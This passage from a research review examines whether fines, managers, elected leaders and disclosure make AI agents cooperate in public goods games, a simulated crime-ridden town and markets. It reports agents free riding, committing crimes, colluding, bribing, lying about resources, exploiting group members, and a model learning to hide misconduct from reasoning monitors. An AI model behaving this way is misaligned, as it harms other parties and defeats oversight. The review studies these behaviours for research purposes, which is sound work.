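| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
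| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The other four models never free rode, but punishment is unlikely to be the reason. GPT-4o hardly ever punished anyone, and GPT-4o-mini chose the group without sanctions about 40 percent of the time. People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence or simply favour friendly exchanges.

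o1-mini did the opposite, leaving the group with sanctions and contributing less and less. In one of its explanations, it wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff because the group had no means of enforcing cooperation. For a selfish player that is correct. In a group of seven, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it.

Joining the group with sanctions did not guarantee cooperation either. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini always joined but contributed only about half its tokens. At high effort, it contributed more but earned less than the 40 tokens it would have earned if every agent had free ridden. Its contributions should have raised average earnings to about 47.5 tokens. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must account for most of the shortfall of about ten tokens.

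Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to more cooperation. That seems right, but the experiments are weak evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. The experiments date from early 2025, and the developers have since replaced all of these models.

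### When fines do not raise contributions

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) repeated Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, replacing the students with agents running on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Teo used six sizes of the model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The level-k theory in the title classifies players by how many steps of other people's reasoning they take into account.

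Adding a punishment stage raises people's contributions in the final round from about 3 tokens to about 15. At every size, Teo's agents contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less with punishment than without it.

Part of the contrast between people and agents comes from how they behave without punishment. People contribute less each round, which leaves a lot for punishment to restore, whereas the agents' contributions stayed level or rose. Agents on the 7-billion-parameter model were still giving 15.6 tokens in the last round, so punishment could have added at most 4.4. Herrmann and colleagues also found that punishment doesn't work on all human groups.

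The agents often punished the wrong players. On three of the six models, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Revenge does not explain this, because agents that received more punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next. The largest model aimed its fines at low contributors, yet even its final contributions fell from 8.0 tokens to 7.5. Teo treats the choice of targets as a secondary finding because the pattern changed with model size and with the word used for the sanction.

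The experiment may also have missed some fines, because agents answered in free text and the program entered a fine of zero when it could not find a number. The recorded amounts are therefore a minimum, and some fines may never have reached their targets. In addition, the contribution prompts that Teo published do not mention a punishment stage, and the sample history in them lists only past contributions and earnings. If agents in the punishment games received the same prompts, they had no threat to respond to when they decided how much to give.

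Higher contributions do not always leave agents better off. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) put four models into one public goods game with punishment: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. When the agents could exchange one-word messages, contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent, but average earnings fell from 184 tokens to 128. Other agents exploited and punished those that said they were willing to cooperate. When the experimenters raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 4, the messages brought contributions to 100 percent and earnings rose slightly.

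*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test in which eight agents running on Llama-3-70B shared restaurant bills. Each agent was assigned a strategy from Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model. Defectors disappeared when the experimenters made punishment cost its target three or six times what it cost the punisher, but took over when Llama chose the amounts. However, a copying formula determined when agents changed strategy.

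### A town where agents can commit crimes

The public goods game gives agents only a few narrow choices. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested sanctions in a simulated town where ten agents could move around, talk, work, vote and commit crimes. They rebuilt Emergence World, Emergence AI's simulation in which a town of agents running on xAI's Grok had turned violent and died out within four days. The Grok model from that simulation is no longer available, so they ran every agent on a later one, grok-4.20-0309-non-reasoning.

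Each agent had a personal profile and 39 tools, four of which were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and setting fire to a building. An agent took one turn per game hour. It needed energy to survive and credits to recharge, and it could gain "Influence", a score that affected its pay.

Study 1 tested prevention, and in its strict version a rule rejected every attempt to use a crime tool before the action took effect. The three strict runs had no crimes, and the rule rejected 87 attempts. Towns without enforcement averaged 12 crimes over three game days, with a range of 0 to 33. Signing and recording every action, without acting on the record, made no clear difference. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tried rules that allowed a limited number of each crime. In one of those runs, the agents reached the limit on intimidation and then switched to punching.

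In Study 2, which compared prevention with deterrence, Hyland-Wood and colleagues made crime more profitable, then let victims and witnesses report it at a police station. A proven report brought an immediate sanction. In one version, proof depended on witnesses, and reports succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes. In the other, the signed record of every action proved any accurate report. Few agents walked to the police station, so the researchers let them report from anywhere in Study 3.

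| Version, five runs each | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Study 2, sanctions with witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Study 2, sanctions with signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Study 2, crimes blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study 3, sanctions with witnesses | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Study 3, sanctions with signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

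Runs lasted three game days in Study 2 and two in Study 3, so their crime totals are not directly comparable. Without enforcement, a town had about 12.7 crimes a day. In Study 3, it had 15.4 a day with witnesses and 11.8 a day with the signed record. Sanctions therefore did not clearly reduce overall crime, even after reporting became easy.

In Study 3, one agent, Anchor, committed 86 percent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The sanctioned agent committed another crime after 49 of the 57 sanctions, with a median wait of one game hour, or one turn. Seven of the eight exceptions came just before the end of a run, when there was little time left to offend. Study 3 also had 32 attacks by criminals on agents that had reported them.

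### How much the town can show about deterrence

Anchor was unusually hard to deter. In its profile, its operator asked it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations", and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. Sanctions hardly penalized Anchor, because they helped it do what its operator had asked. The 54 sanctions were also spread over ten separate runs, so Anchor received only five or six in each before the town started again.

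An agent that calculated perfectly would also have kept offending in the town, because crime was profitable. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that an act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of Influence and that a proven report lost the offender 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. Even with certain proof, victims and witnesses would have had to report more than 38 percent of crimes to make intimidation unprofitable.

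But the agents showed little sign of weighing the gains from crime. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues switched off the effects of Influence, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. They conclude that crime depended more on an agent's profile than on what it could gain.

The other nine agents may have responded to the threat. Without enforcement, they committed a total of 2.6 crimes a day. With the signed record, this fell to 0.6 in Study 2 and 1.1 in Study 3, but with witnesses it did not fall consistently. These agents received only three of the sanctions in Study 3, so most of them cannot have been reacting to their own punishment. In the versions with the signed record, their prompts included the statement that a reported crime is always proven, which may have deterred them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that they never varied this statement and the quality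 of the proof separately.

These results come from one model family, which the authors chose for its violence, and from only five short runs per version. In Study 2, runs with the same rules had between 2 and 123 crimes. All three authors also helped design the technology that blocked the crimes. They registered their plans before the main runs and published every result, which limits bias, but the finding that sanctions fail favours their own product. The finding on prevention is more reliable, though less surprising, because an action that the software rejects cannot take effect whatever model the agent uses.

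### Why a sanction may fail to deter an agent

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, notes that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent sanctioned in one round may not know about it in the next. Johnson therefore argues that sanctions must be access limits that the system enforces. This is a sound argument about design, but Johnson's simulation never triggered the proposed sanctions. Forgetting also does not explain Anchor's behaviour, because the agents in the town could read about their sanctions.

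Agents also usually have nothing of their own to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that AI systems with property rights could be deterred much as people and companies are, and proposes that agents hold registered capital or insurance to cover any damage they do.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, make the fullest case that the law can deter AI agents. They argue that agents already pursue goals that no human fully controls, and that almost any goal requires money and computing power. If an agent would lose more of these by breaking a rule than it would gain, a competent agent will follow the rule. The argument does not require the agent to be conscious or to feel fear.

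The law has to punish the right agent, but one request may start many temporary copies running on several companies' models, and most of them may be gone by the time anyone complains. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It would hold assets and pay damages, so the agents in charge would have a reason to keep out others that might waste its money or break the law.

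No experiment has tested this legal design, and Anchor shows a gap in its reasoning. Losing resources matters to an agent whose goal takes time and money, such as building a business. It matters much less to an agent prompted to start a fight, because the agent can do that with whatever it has left. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that a sanction may change nothing if it leaves the prompt unchanged. That fits Anchor but is too pessimistic about agents with ordinary commercial goals.

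### Threats stated in advance

If an operator tells an agent to save money, a fine counts against the agent's task, so the agent can have a reason to avoid it without owning property or feeling fear. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested whether agents take fines into account. They told twelve language models to act as a company's purchasing assistant, keep costs down and order toner cartridges. An environmental regulation required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800.

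Breaking the rule saved $2,400. Some prompts did not mention a fine. Others described an unlikely audit with a $2,400 fine, a possible audit with a $4,800 fine, or a likely audit with a $7,200 fine. Even if the smallest fine were certain, it would only cancel out the saving.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash behaved almost exactly as an economist would predict once a fine was involved. When the regulation was worded as a command, the model complied 100 percent of the time if the prompt didn't mention fines, 34 percent with the small fine, and 100 percent with the large one. Introducing a fine can also reduce compliance in people. In a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, parents collected their children late more often after a daycare introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

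Five of the twelve models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Grok 4.1 Fast, still complied every time when the prompt combined the command with the small fine. But when the prompt only mentioned that a regulation existed, the small fine reduced Grok's compliance from 60 to 8 percent and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from 93 to 40 percent. Okamoto and colleagues always paired the small fine with an unlikely audit, so the agents may have reacted to the low chance of an audit rather than to the fine itself.

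News of a peer's punishment had a large effect on compliance. When the prompt also mentioned that a peer company had been fined, Grok's compliance under the small fine rose from 8 to 92 percent. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was significant in only two models. If this carries over to markets, a platform should publicise the sanctions it imposes.

With the weaker wording and the small fine, a user could undo this effect by mentioning an urgent deadline, which brought every model down to 9 percent compliance or less. Okamoto and colleagues repeated each request only 25 times, so small differences are weak evidence. The agents also made isolated decisions and never paid a fine, so the experiment shows how models respond to a description of enforcement, not to punishment itself.

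One version of Grok changed its purchases sharply when the information about fines changed, while another, playing Anchor, ignored repeated sanctions. The models and settings differ, but the most likely explanation is that the purchasing agent was told to save money and Anchor was told to create conflict. An agent that sells laptops for profit is more like the purchaser. For the same reason, a model that free rides because it calculates that nobody will punish it may be easier to deter than its record suggests. Some reasoning models have cooperated once a manager could punish them.

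### What an agent learns from being punished

Punishment can also work by teaching, but a model penalised during training may learn the wrong lesson. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares AI incidents with theories of crime and finds no sign that the agents anticipated sanctions. It also draws on criminologists' observation that some offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. Similarly, a model that loses reward whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to misbehave without mentioning it there. The paper proposes keeping the signals that developers penalise separate from those they use for monitoring.

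Madmoun and Lahlou also had agents play a series of simpler games before the public goods game with punishment. After each game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons from the results, and the experimenters added them to the agents' prompts. Agents with these lessons earned 154 tokens on average, compared with 212 for agents that had played no earlier games.

The lessons themselves lowered the agents' earnings. When the experimenters replaced them with neutral advice, such as to consider the options carefully, agents that had played the same games earned more, at 251 tokens. The first games in the series were short ones in which betrayal earns more, and many agents still expected this in a longer game where cooperation could have earned more. This pessimism appeared in 62 percent of the reasoning that Madmoun and Lahlou examined from agents with strategic lessons, and in less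 than 5 percent from those with neutral advice. However, the reported cooperation rate was zero in both groups, so the higher earnings do not show that neutral advice made agents cooperate.

A note in an agent's memory can therefore change its behaviour considerably, for better or worse. A note saying "Your listing was false and cost your operator $400" might make a seller's agent more careful, while one saying "other sellers will report you" might prompt it to report them first. Nobody seems to have tested which wording works. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether other agents' disapproval alone changes an agent's later conduct, and suggests testing this in simulations.

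### Reaching the person who writes the prompt

The simplest way to stop Anchor would have been to rewrite its profile. An agent may be unable or unwilling to do that, but its operator can do it in minutes. A fine that reaches the operator can therefore deter misconduct even if the agent never learns of it, as long as the operator notices the cost, can tell what caused it and stands to lose more than it gains from the misconduct.

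Holding operators liable works best when they asked for the misconduct or could easily have prevented it. Arbel and colleagues accept that operators should be liable in such cases, but argue that liability alone is not enough. An operator may be abroad or have no money. Even a careful operator cannot foresee every decision an agent will make, and checking each one would defeat the purpose of using an agent. A fine may lead the operator to buy a better model or stop using the agent for risky tasks, but it cannot ensure that the agent's next decision is good.

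### When deterrence is not enough

In the town, a sanction took some of Anchor's Influence but left all its tools in place, so it could protect others only by changing Anchor's behaviour. A ban after the first proven crime would have contained Anchor, preventing any more crimes in that run whether or not it cared about being punished. The ban would have had to take effect almost immediately, because Anchor usually committed another crime within one turn. But a fast ban is dangerous if the evidence is poor, since misaligned agents have used false reports to get honest rivals removed.

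Preventive rules, such as the one that rejected crime tools, don't rely on reports, so there is no reporter to attack. But they can only block what software can recognise. Hyland-Wood and colleagues blocked four tools that were crimes by definition, but their agents could still use the other tools to insult, mislead or conspire against one another. The researchers did not measure how much useful activity a stricter rule would block.

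Software on a classifieds board can refuse a listing from a seller who has not paid a bond, but it cannot detect from the listing alone whether a laptop's battery is worn. The board would have to inspect the laptop before the sale, which is expensive, or wait for a buyer to complain and then penalise the seller. Offences that software cannot detect from the listing still require deterrence and containment, and the board has to decide whether to restrict the agent's access, take money from the operator, or do both.

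## Does a central enforcer make AI agents cooperate?

Groups of AI agents often cooperate more under a central enforcer, but some published figures overstate the effect. In the most detailed experiment with an AI manager, most of the improvement that the researchers credited to enforcement came from letting the agents talk. Enforcement made a clearer difference when a manager oversaw groups that mixed several models, and when a program fined firms by published rules in a simulated market. No study seems to have compared a punishment fund with peer punishment among AI agents.

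### A manager who can fine and reward

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds. They gave each agent 20 tokens per round and told it to maximise its own earnings. They multiplied all contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among the group, so an agent got back 0.32 tokens for each token it contributed. An agent therefore earned 13.6 tokens more in a round by keeping all 20 tokens than by contributing them.

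In most versions, one of the five agents was the manager, who served as the designated enforcer. The manager saw what each agent had contributed, while the others saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on fines and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on a fine took three tokens from another agent, and each token spent on a reward gave another agent three. The manager paid for both out of its own earnings, since the group had no punishment fund.

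Even a selfish manager has a reason to punish in this game. If the manager spends 5 tokens on a fine, the free rider loses 15, which is more than the free rider gained by keeping everything. If the free rider then contributes all 20 tokens in the next round, the manager gets 6.4 tokens back. But the budget covers fines of that size for only two agents per round.

The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Alibaba's Qwen Plus. All date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Seyedin and colleagues counted an agent as cooperating in any round in which it contributed anything, even a single token.

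### How much of the effect is talk

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement gets free riders to cooperate. In groups without a manager, Grok agents cooperated 16 percent of the time and Qwen agents never did. With a manager, Grok agents always cooperated, and Qwen agents did so 56 to 76 percent of the time, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or rotating.

However, the agents with a manager could also send public and private messages, while those without one could not communicate. Another of their experiments allowed messages without a manager, which is a fairer comparison. The table shows how often agents cooperated when all five ran on the same model. Two figures in the first column come from two experiments with the same conditions.

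| Model | No messages, no manager | Messages, no manager | Messages and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100%, 100% | 100% | 96–100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7%, 99.5% | 100% | 96–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96%, 55.5% | 93% | 96–100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64%, 97% | 100% | 96–100% |
| Grok 3 | 16%, 4.5% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0%, 0% | 62% | 56–76% |

With messages alone, Grok cooperated 95 percent of the time and Qwen 62 percent, so the manager added about five points for Grok and made no clear difference for Qwen. Public messages mattered most. With only private messages, Grok cooperated 77.5 percent of the time, and Gemini fell to 31.5 percent, below its rate without any messages in the same experiment.

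The figures also vary a lot between experiments. Under identical conditions, Gemini cooperated 96 percent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 percent in another. Qwen's rate with an elected manager rose to between 88.5 and 96.5 percent when the prompt included a statement about whether the other players were people or AI systems. Most conditions had only five runs, and Seyedin and colleagues do not estimate the variation between runs, so the manager may have helped Qwen a lot or not at all.

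Adding a manager did not stop Qwen from breaking promises. Seyedin and colleagues flagged a promise as broken if the contribution missed the announced amount by more than 5 tokens or a quarter. Over all the experiments, Qwen broke 13.3 percent of its explicit promises, far more than any other model. They flagged 13 to 33 percent of promises from Qwen agents with a manager, compared with 20 percent from Qwen agents with the same messages and no manager.

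### Mixed groups

The best evidence that a manager helps agents cooperate comes from groups in which each agent ran on a different model. Each mix included five of the six models, and the agents could always exchange messages. With an elected manager, all six mixes cooperated 99 to 100 percent of the time, and even Qwen contributed an average of 19 of its 20 tokens.

Seyedin and colleagues then removed the manager and kept everything else the same. Cooperation hardly changed in the mix without Qwen, but fell by 9 to 19.5 points in the five mixes with Qwen. In the mixes with Qwen and Grok, both models' contributions had dropped towards zero by the last round.

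They infer that cooperative peers can hold one free rider in check, but not two. In support, they report that four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5 percent of the time without a manager. But the mix without Grok also had just one habitual free rider, and its cooperation still fell by 13.5 points without a manager. Four Claude agents may be better at restraining a free rider than four agents running on different models. Each mix was run only twice without a manager, so it is hard to be sure.

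The choice of manager also matters. In another experiment, one model managed four agents running on a different model. Claude agents contributed 19.9 tokens each under a Grok manager but only 10 under a Qwen manager. The lower figure is half of what Claude agents gave when they could talk and had no manager, so a poor manager may be worse than none. The most reliable contributors were not the best managers either, as groups earned more under Grok than under GPT-4o.

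It is unclear whether fines contributed much to these results. Seyedin and colleagues list no punishments or rewards for the runs in which one model managed another. If that count is complete, the agents were responding to the manager's presence, its messages, or what it might do. None of the twelve experiments compared a manager that could only fine with one that could only reward. That comparison would be useful because language models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment mostly chose rewards over punishments.

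### What agents do to become manager

When the manager received a salary of 5 tokens per round, more models offered private deals. Without the salary, only Claude and Qwen did so, making 20 and 12 offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round). With it, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which had made no offers before, made between 1.4 and 7.2. GPT-4o made no offers in either case.

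Seyedin and colleagues describe these deals as trading favours for votes, but some were harmless. In one of their examples, a Qwen agent offered to contribute 10 tokens if another agent did the same, which is ordinary cooperation. They had not checked the classification against human judgement, so the increase is better evidence that private bargaining rose than that corruption did.

Elections took place every five rounds. The manager defended its record, the candidates gave speeches, and the agent with the most votes won. Groups running on a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48, and each time the job passed between Claude and Grok. Agents split their votes among several challengers, which helped the sitting manager win.

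Seyedin and colleagues see this as a failure of democracy. But a group of five Claude agents gains little by replacing one Claude manager with another, and mixed groups that cooperated almost all the time had little to complain about. A better test would be to give a group a manager that fines honest agents and see whether the other agents vote it out.

### Elected leaders who cannot punish

Agents seem able to choose between leaders when the candidates differ. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of eight agents share a resource for up to six cycles. The leader proposed a policy, reported on everyone's harvest and opened the discussion, but could not fine anyone. The experimenters gave the candidates different characters, from altruistic to competitive. Voters mostly chose candidates who put the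 group first, and competitive candidates often received no votes.

Across three models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55 percent more in total than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long. Leadership can therefore help without any power to punish, which is another reason to be cautious about attributing cooperation under a manager to the manager's fines.

The improvement in groups with elections may come partly from altruistic agents rather than from the election. Four of the eight agents in these groups were candidates, and some had instructions to put others first. The groups without leaders had no such agents.

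The results for permanent leaders help to separate the two effects. These are the figures for GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful:

| Leadership | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 118 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 179 |
| Permanent, cooperative | 5.8 | 221 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 | 101 |

A single cooperative leader did better than elected ones, so leadership itself seems to help. A competitive leader did worse than no leader. Elections are therefore most useful as insurance for a group that doesn't know what kind of leader it would otherwise get.

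### Central power without a duty to enforce

A bad leader is more dangerous when it has more power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw on a common pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Ordinary agents could each take up to $30 per round. The remaining money then doubled, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained.

In one version, all four agents were equal. In the others, one agent moved last, after seeing what the rest had taken. A "boss" could take at most $30, like everyone else, while a "king" could take everything that remained. In the last version, the king also told the others the size of the pool and could lie about it. The share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5 percent lower under a boss than among equals, 72.7 percent lower under a king, and 87.3 percent lower under a king who could lie.

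These figures are averages over eleven models, whose results differed widely. Under a king who could not lie, the pool survived in all five runs with GPT-4o and in none with GPT-5. The king had no power to fine others for taking too much, so the experiment tests privilege rather than enforcement. Still, it gives a reason to separate the power to punish from access to the resource, whereas the manager in Seyedin and colleagues' game was also a player.

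This problem persists with newer models. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026), 30 agents running on GPT-6 Luna could each act alone or join a group to share a fixed cost. Each group had a "centre", an agent that could take money from the group's members. Exploited members always left at the next opportunity, but the centres still captured 92 percent of the gains from sharing costs. When everyone started under a single centre, the centres captured 104 percent of the gains, so the members ended up slightly worse off than if they had stayed alone.

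The threat of leaving is weaker in large groups. If m members share a cost of 1, the centre's share rises by 1/(m(m − 1)) when one of them leaves, which is a sixth in a group of three but a ninetieth in a group of ten. By this formula, with the values in the experiment, the threat should deter exploitation in groups of up to seven. Luna still began to exploit someone in about a fifth of its decisions in groups of three to seven, and departed members could later return or be replaced. In the same situations, OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Sol chose to start exploiting in 42 percent of all cases, compared with 32 percent for Luna. These centres did not police free riders, so the study shows how agents use central power but not whether they would use it to enforce a rule.

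### An enforcer bound by published rules

Taking away an enforcer's discretion is one way to limit its power. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this in a simulated market with two firms and two products. A language model ran each firm and chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not talk, but they could still collude by dividing the market, with each leaving one product to the other.

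The experiment had three versions. In the first, the firms simply tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program looked for signs of collusion in the firms' output, such as one firm dominating a product, and a second program applied a published scale of sanctions:

- A warning carried no penalty.
- Fines took 35, then 75, then 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
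- A suspension stopped a firm's production for several rounds, typically five.

Firms that returned to competition could earn credits that reduced later fines. Neither program used a language model, and the enforcer could take only the steps listed in the rules.

The design assumes that deterring collusion requires pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion in a round, p is the chance that the collusion leads to a sanction, and S is the expected loss from that sanction. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra $100 and the enforcer sanctions it half the time, the expected loss from each sanction must be at least $200.

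| 90 runs per version | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and with GPT-5 Mini, collusion was higher with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, but it took 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs. The rules also blocked 244 requests for a suspension because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough.

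Sanctions worked better on the firms than on the main offender in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, probably because the firms were instructed to make money.

Two features of the design make the effect hard to interpret. The collusion score used market concentration and specialisation, which the detector also monitored, so firms may have learned to keep both low without competing harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Profits also fell by 16 percent, but the fines caused part of that fall.

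The enforced version also gave firms more information. They received a notice every round about what the enforcer was monitoring, their current status and how to recover from a penalty. Firms under the written ban saw the same text each time. A version with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

### Discretion or rules

No experiment has tested a manager with discretion and an enforcer bound by rules in the same game, so their results cannot be ranked. A manager can misjudge, go easy on offenders or bargain over its job. A program that applies fixed rules does not campaign or bargain to keep its role, but it can act only on what its designers chose to measure.

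Suppose a classifieds board automatically fines any seller whose buyers return more than 5 percent of their laptops. A dishonest seller could ship just enough good laptops to keep returns at 4.9 percent. A manager who read the complaints might notice that every returned laptop had the same worn battery. The board could let a manager open cases while published rules limit the penalties, but nobody seems to have tested such an arrangement with AI agents.

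### The missing test of funds against peers

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing central and peer enforcement. In its barter market, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. Ng and Shen ran the market for 200 rounds under eight arrangements, while adding up to 16 agents programmed to disrupt it.

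In one arrangement, agents could give up some of their own earnings to punish others. Another had a regulator modelled on *Institutional AI*, and a third had a court that heard complaints. The other five relied on a public reputation score, binding contracts, the freedom to cut ties with a partner, a mediator, or communication alone.

The mediator did best. Two agents could hand their trade over to it, and it would carry out the exchange under a policy that the agents had voted for in advance. This prevented theft, because neither agent could take the other's goods and leave once both had handed over the trade. In a second phase, Ng and Shen wrote increasingly effective prompts for disruptive agents. The most effective one reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3 percent without causing the market to collapse.

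*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with six models and four simpler games. Mediators and binding contracts produced more cooperation than repeated play or reputation. It did not test peer punishment or a punishment fund.

Ng and Shen's market included peer punishment but no fund that the agents had to pay into, so it cannot show whether agents would pay for a regulator or leave others to pay for it, as second-order free riders do. In the collusion experiment, enforcement also cost the firms nothing unless they were fined.

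The existing experiments on public goods games cover only half of the possible combinations of who decides and who pays:

| | The punisher pays | A common fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent may punish | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | No experiment found |
| One agent decides | Seyedin and colleagues | No experiment found |

The two experiments in the table also cannot be compared with each other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let their agents change groups but not talk, and Seyedin and colleagues did the reverse for most of theirs. The only models used in both experiments were GPT-4o and one version of DeepSeek.

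A useful experiment would run all four combinations with the same models, the same messages and the same price for a fine. It would also need a group that could talk but not punish, since talking accounted for most of the improvement in Grok. It should test the fund with and without second-order punishment, since that difference mattered so much among people.

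## Can an enforcer be bribed, and does openness prevent it?

Both people and AI agents with the power to punish have accepted bribes to let free riders go unpunished. Publishing the payments and punishments restored much of the lost cooperation in some human groups. Among AI agents, publishing them lowered a group's earnings more often than it raised them, partly because members who saw that bribes worked began to offer their own.

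### Paying the leader instead of the group

*Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues, 2017) starts with a public goods game in which a leader uses tax money to punish free riders. It then lets players offer the leader some of their points, without calling this a bribe.

The 274 participants, all in Canada, played in groups of four to seven. In each round, everyone had 10 points to divide, and a randomly chosen player acted as leader. For each member, the leader could accept the payment offered, punish the member or do nothing, so the leader could not both take a member's payment and punish that member.

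When players could bribe the leader, they contributed 25 percent less to the common pot, a drop of 1.4 points per round. This is partly because the leader gained more from a bribe than from a contribution. In about half the groups, each contributed point returned 0.3 points to every player, so the leader gained 0.3 points if a member contributed a point but a full point if the member paid it as a bribe. In the other groups, the return was 0.6 points, still less than the full point from a bribe.

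Leaders with more power to punish had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe. These strong leaders took three points from an offender for each tax point they spent on punishment, while weak leaders took only one. When the return on contributions was low, strong leaders raised contributions in the game without bribery but lowered them in the game with bribery.

### What disclosure changed for people

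According to Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire*, players normally saw only what the leader did to them. Muthukrishna and colleagues tested two kinds of disclosure. Under partial disclosure, everyone saw how much the leader had contributed. Under full disclosure, they also saw each member's anonymized contribution and payment, and how the leader had responded.

The table compares contributions with those in the same game without bribery. It gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely contributions varied.

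| Leader and return on contributions | Bribery, no disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak leader, low return | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Strong leader, low return | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.06 |
| Weak leader, high return | −0.39 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Strong leader, high return | −0.57 | −0.44 | −0.25 |

Full disclosure undid nearly all the damage when leaders were strong and the return was low, and more than half of it when the return was high. When leaders were weak and the return was low, full disclosure made no difference and partial disclosure reduced contributions further. That reduction was the only significant harm from openness in the eight comparisons. The article's title is accurate, but its results mostly favour full disclosure.

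In a later essay, *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, Muthukrishna (2018) argues that openness shows people what others do, which discourages bribery only if people already disapprove of it. Muthukrishna writes that in a poor country with a weak government, transparency "tells you the price of the bribe".

Two other experiments suggest that expectations affect bribery. *Conditional bribery* (2023) reports that people in 18 nations offered more bribes to those they expected to accept them, and that these expectations were often wrong. *Transparency reduces bribery by shaping beliefs in a public goods experiment* (Corrado, Corrado and Marazzi) reports that players offered a computerised bureaucrat more bribes when information about corruption was not public. Openness may therefore reduce bribery where people overestimate how common it is, and increase it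 where they underestimate it.

### When harsher fines help the bribers

Evolutionary models show what happens over a longer period, as players copy whoever earns more. *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2013) adds a briber to the 2010 model of Sigmund and colleagues. The briber contributes nothing to the common pot and pays the central authority 0.35, half the fund's normal fee of 0.7, to avoid being fined.

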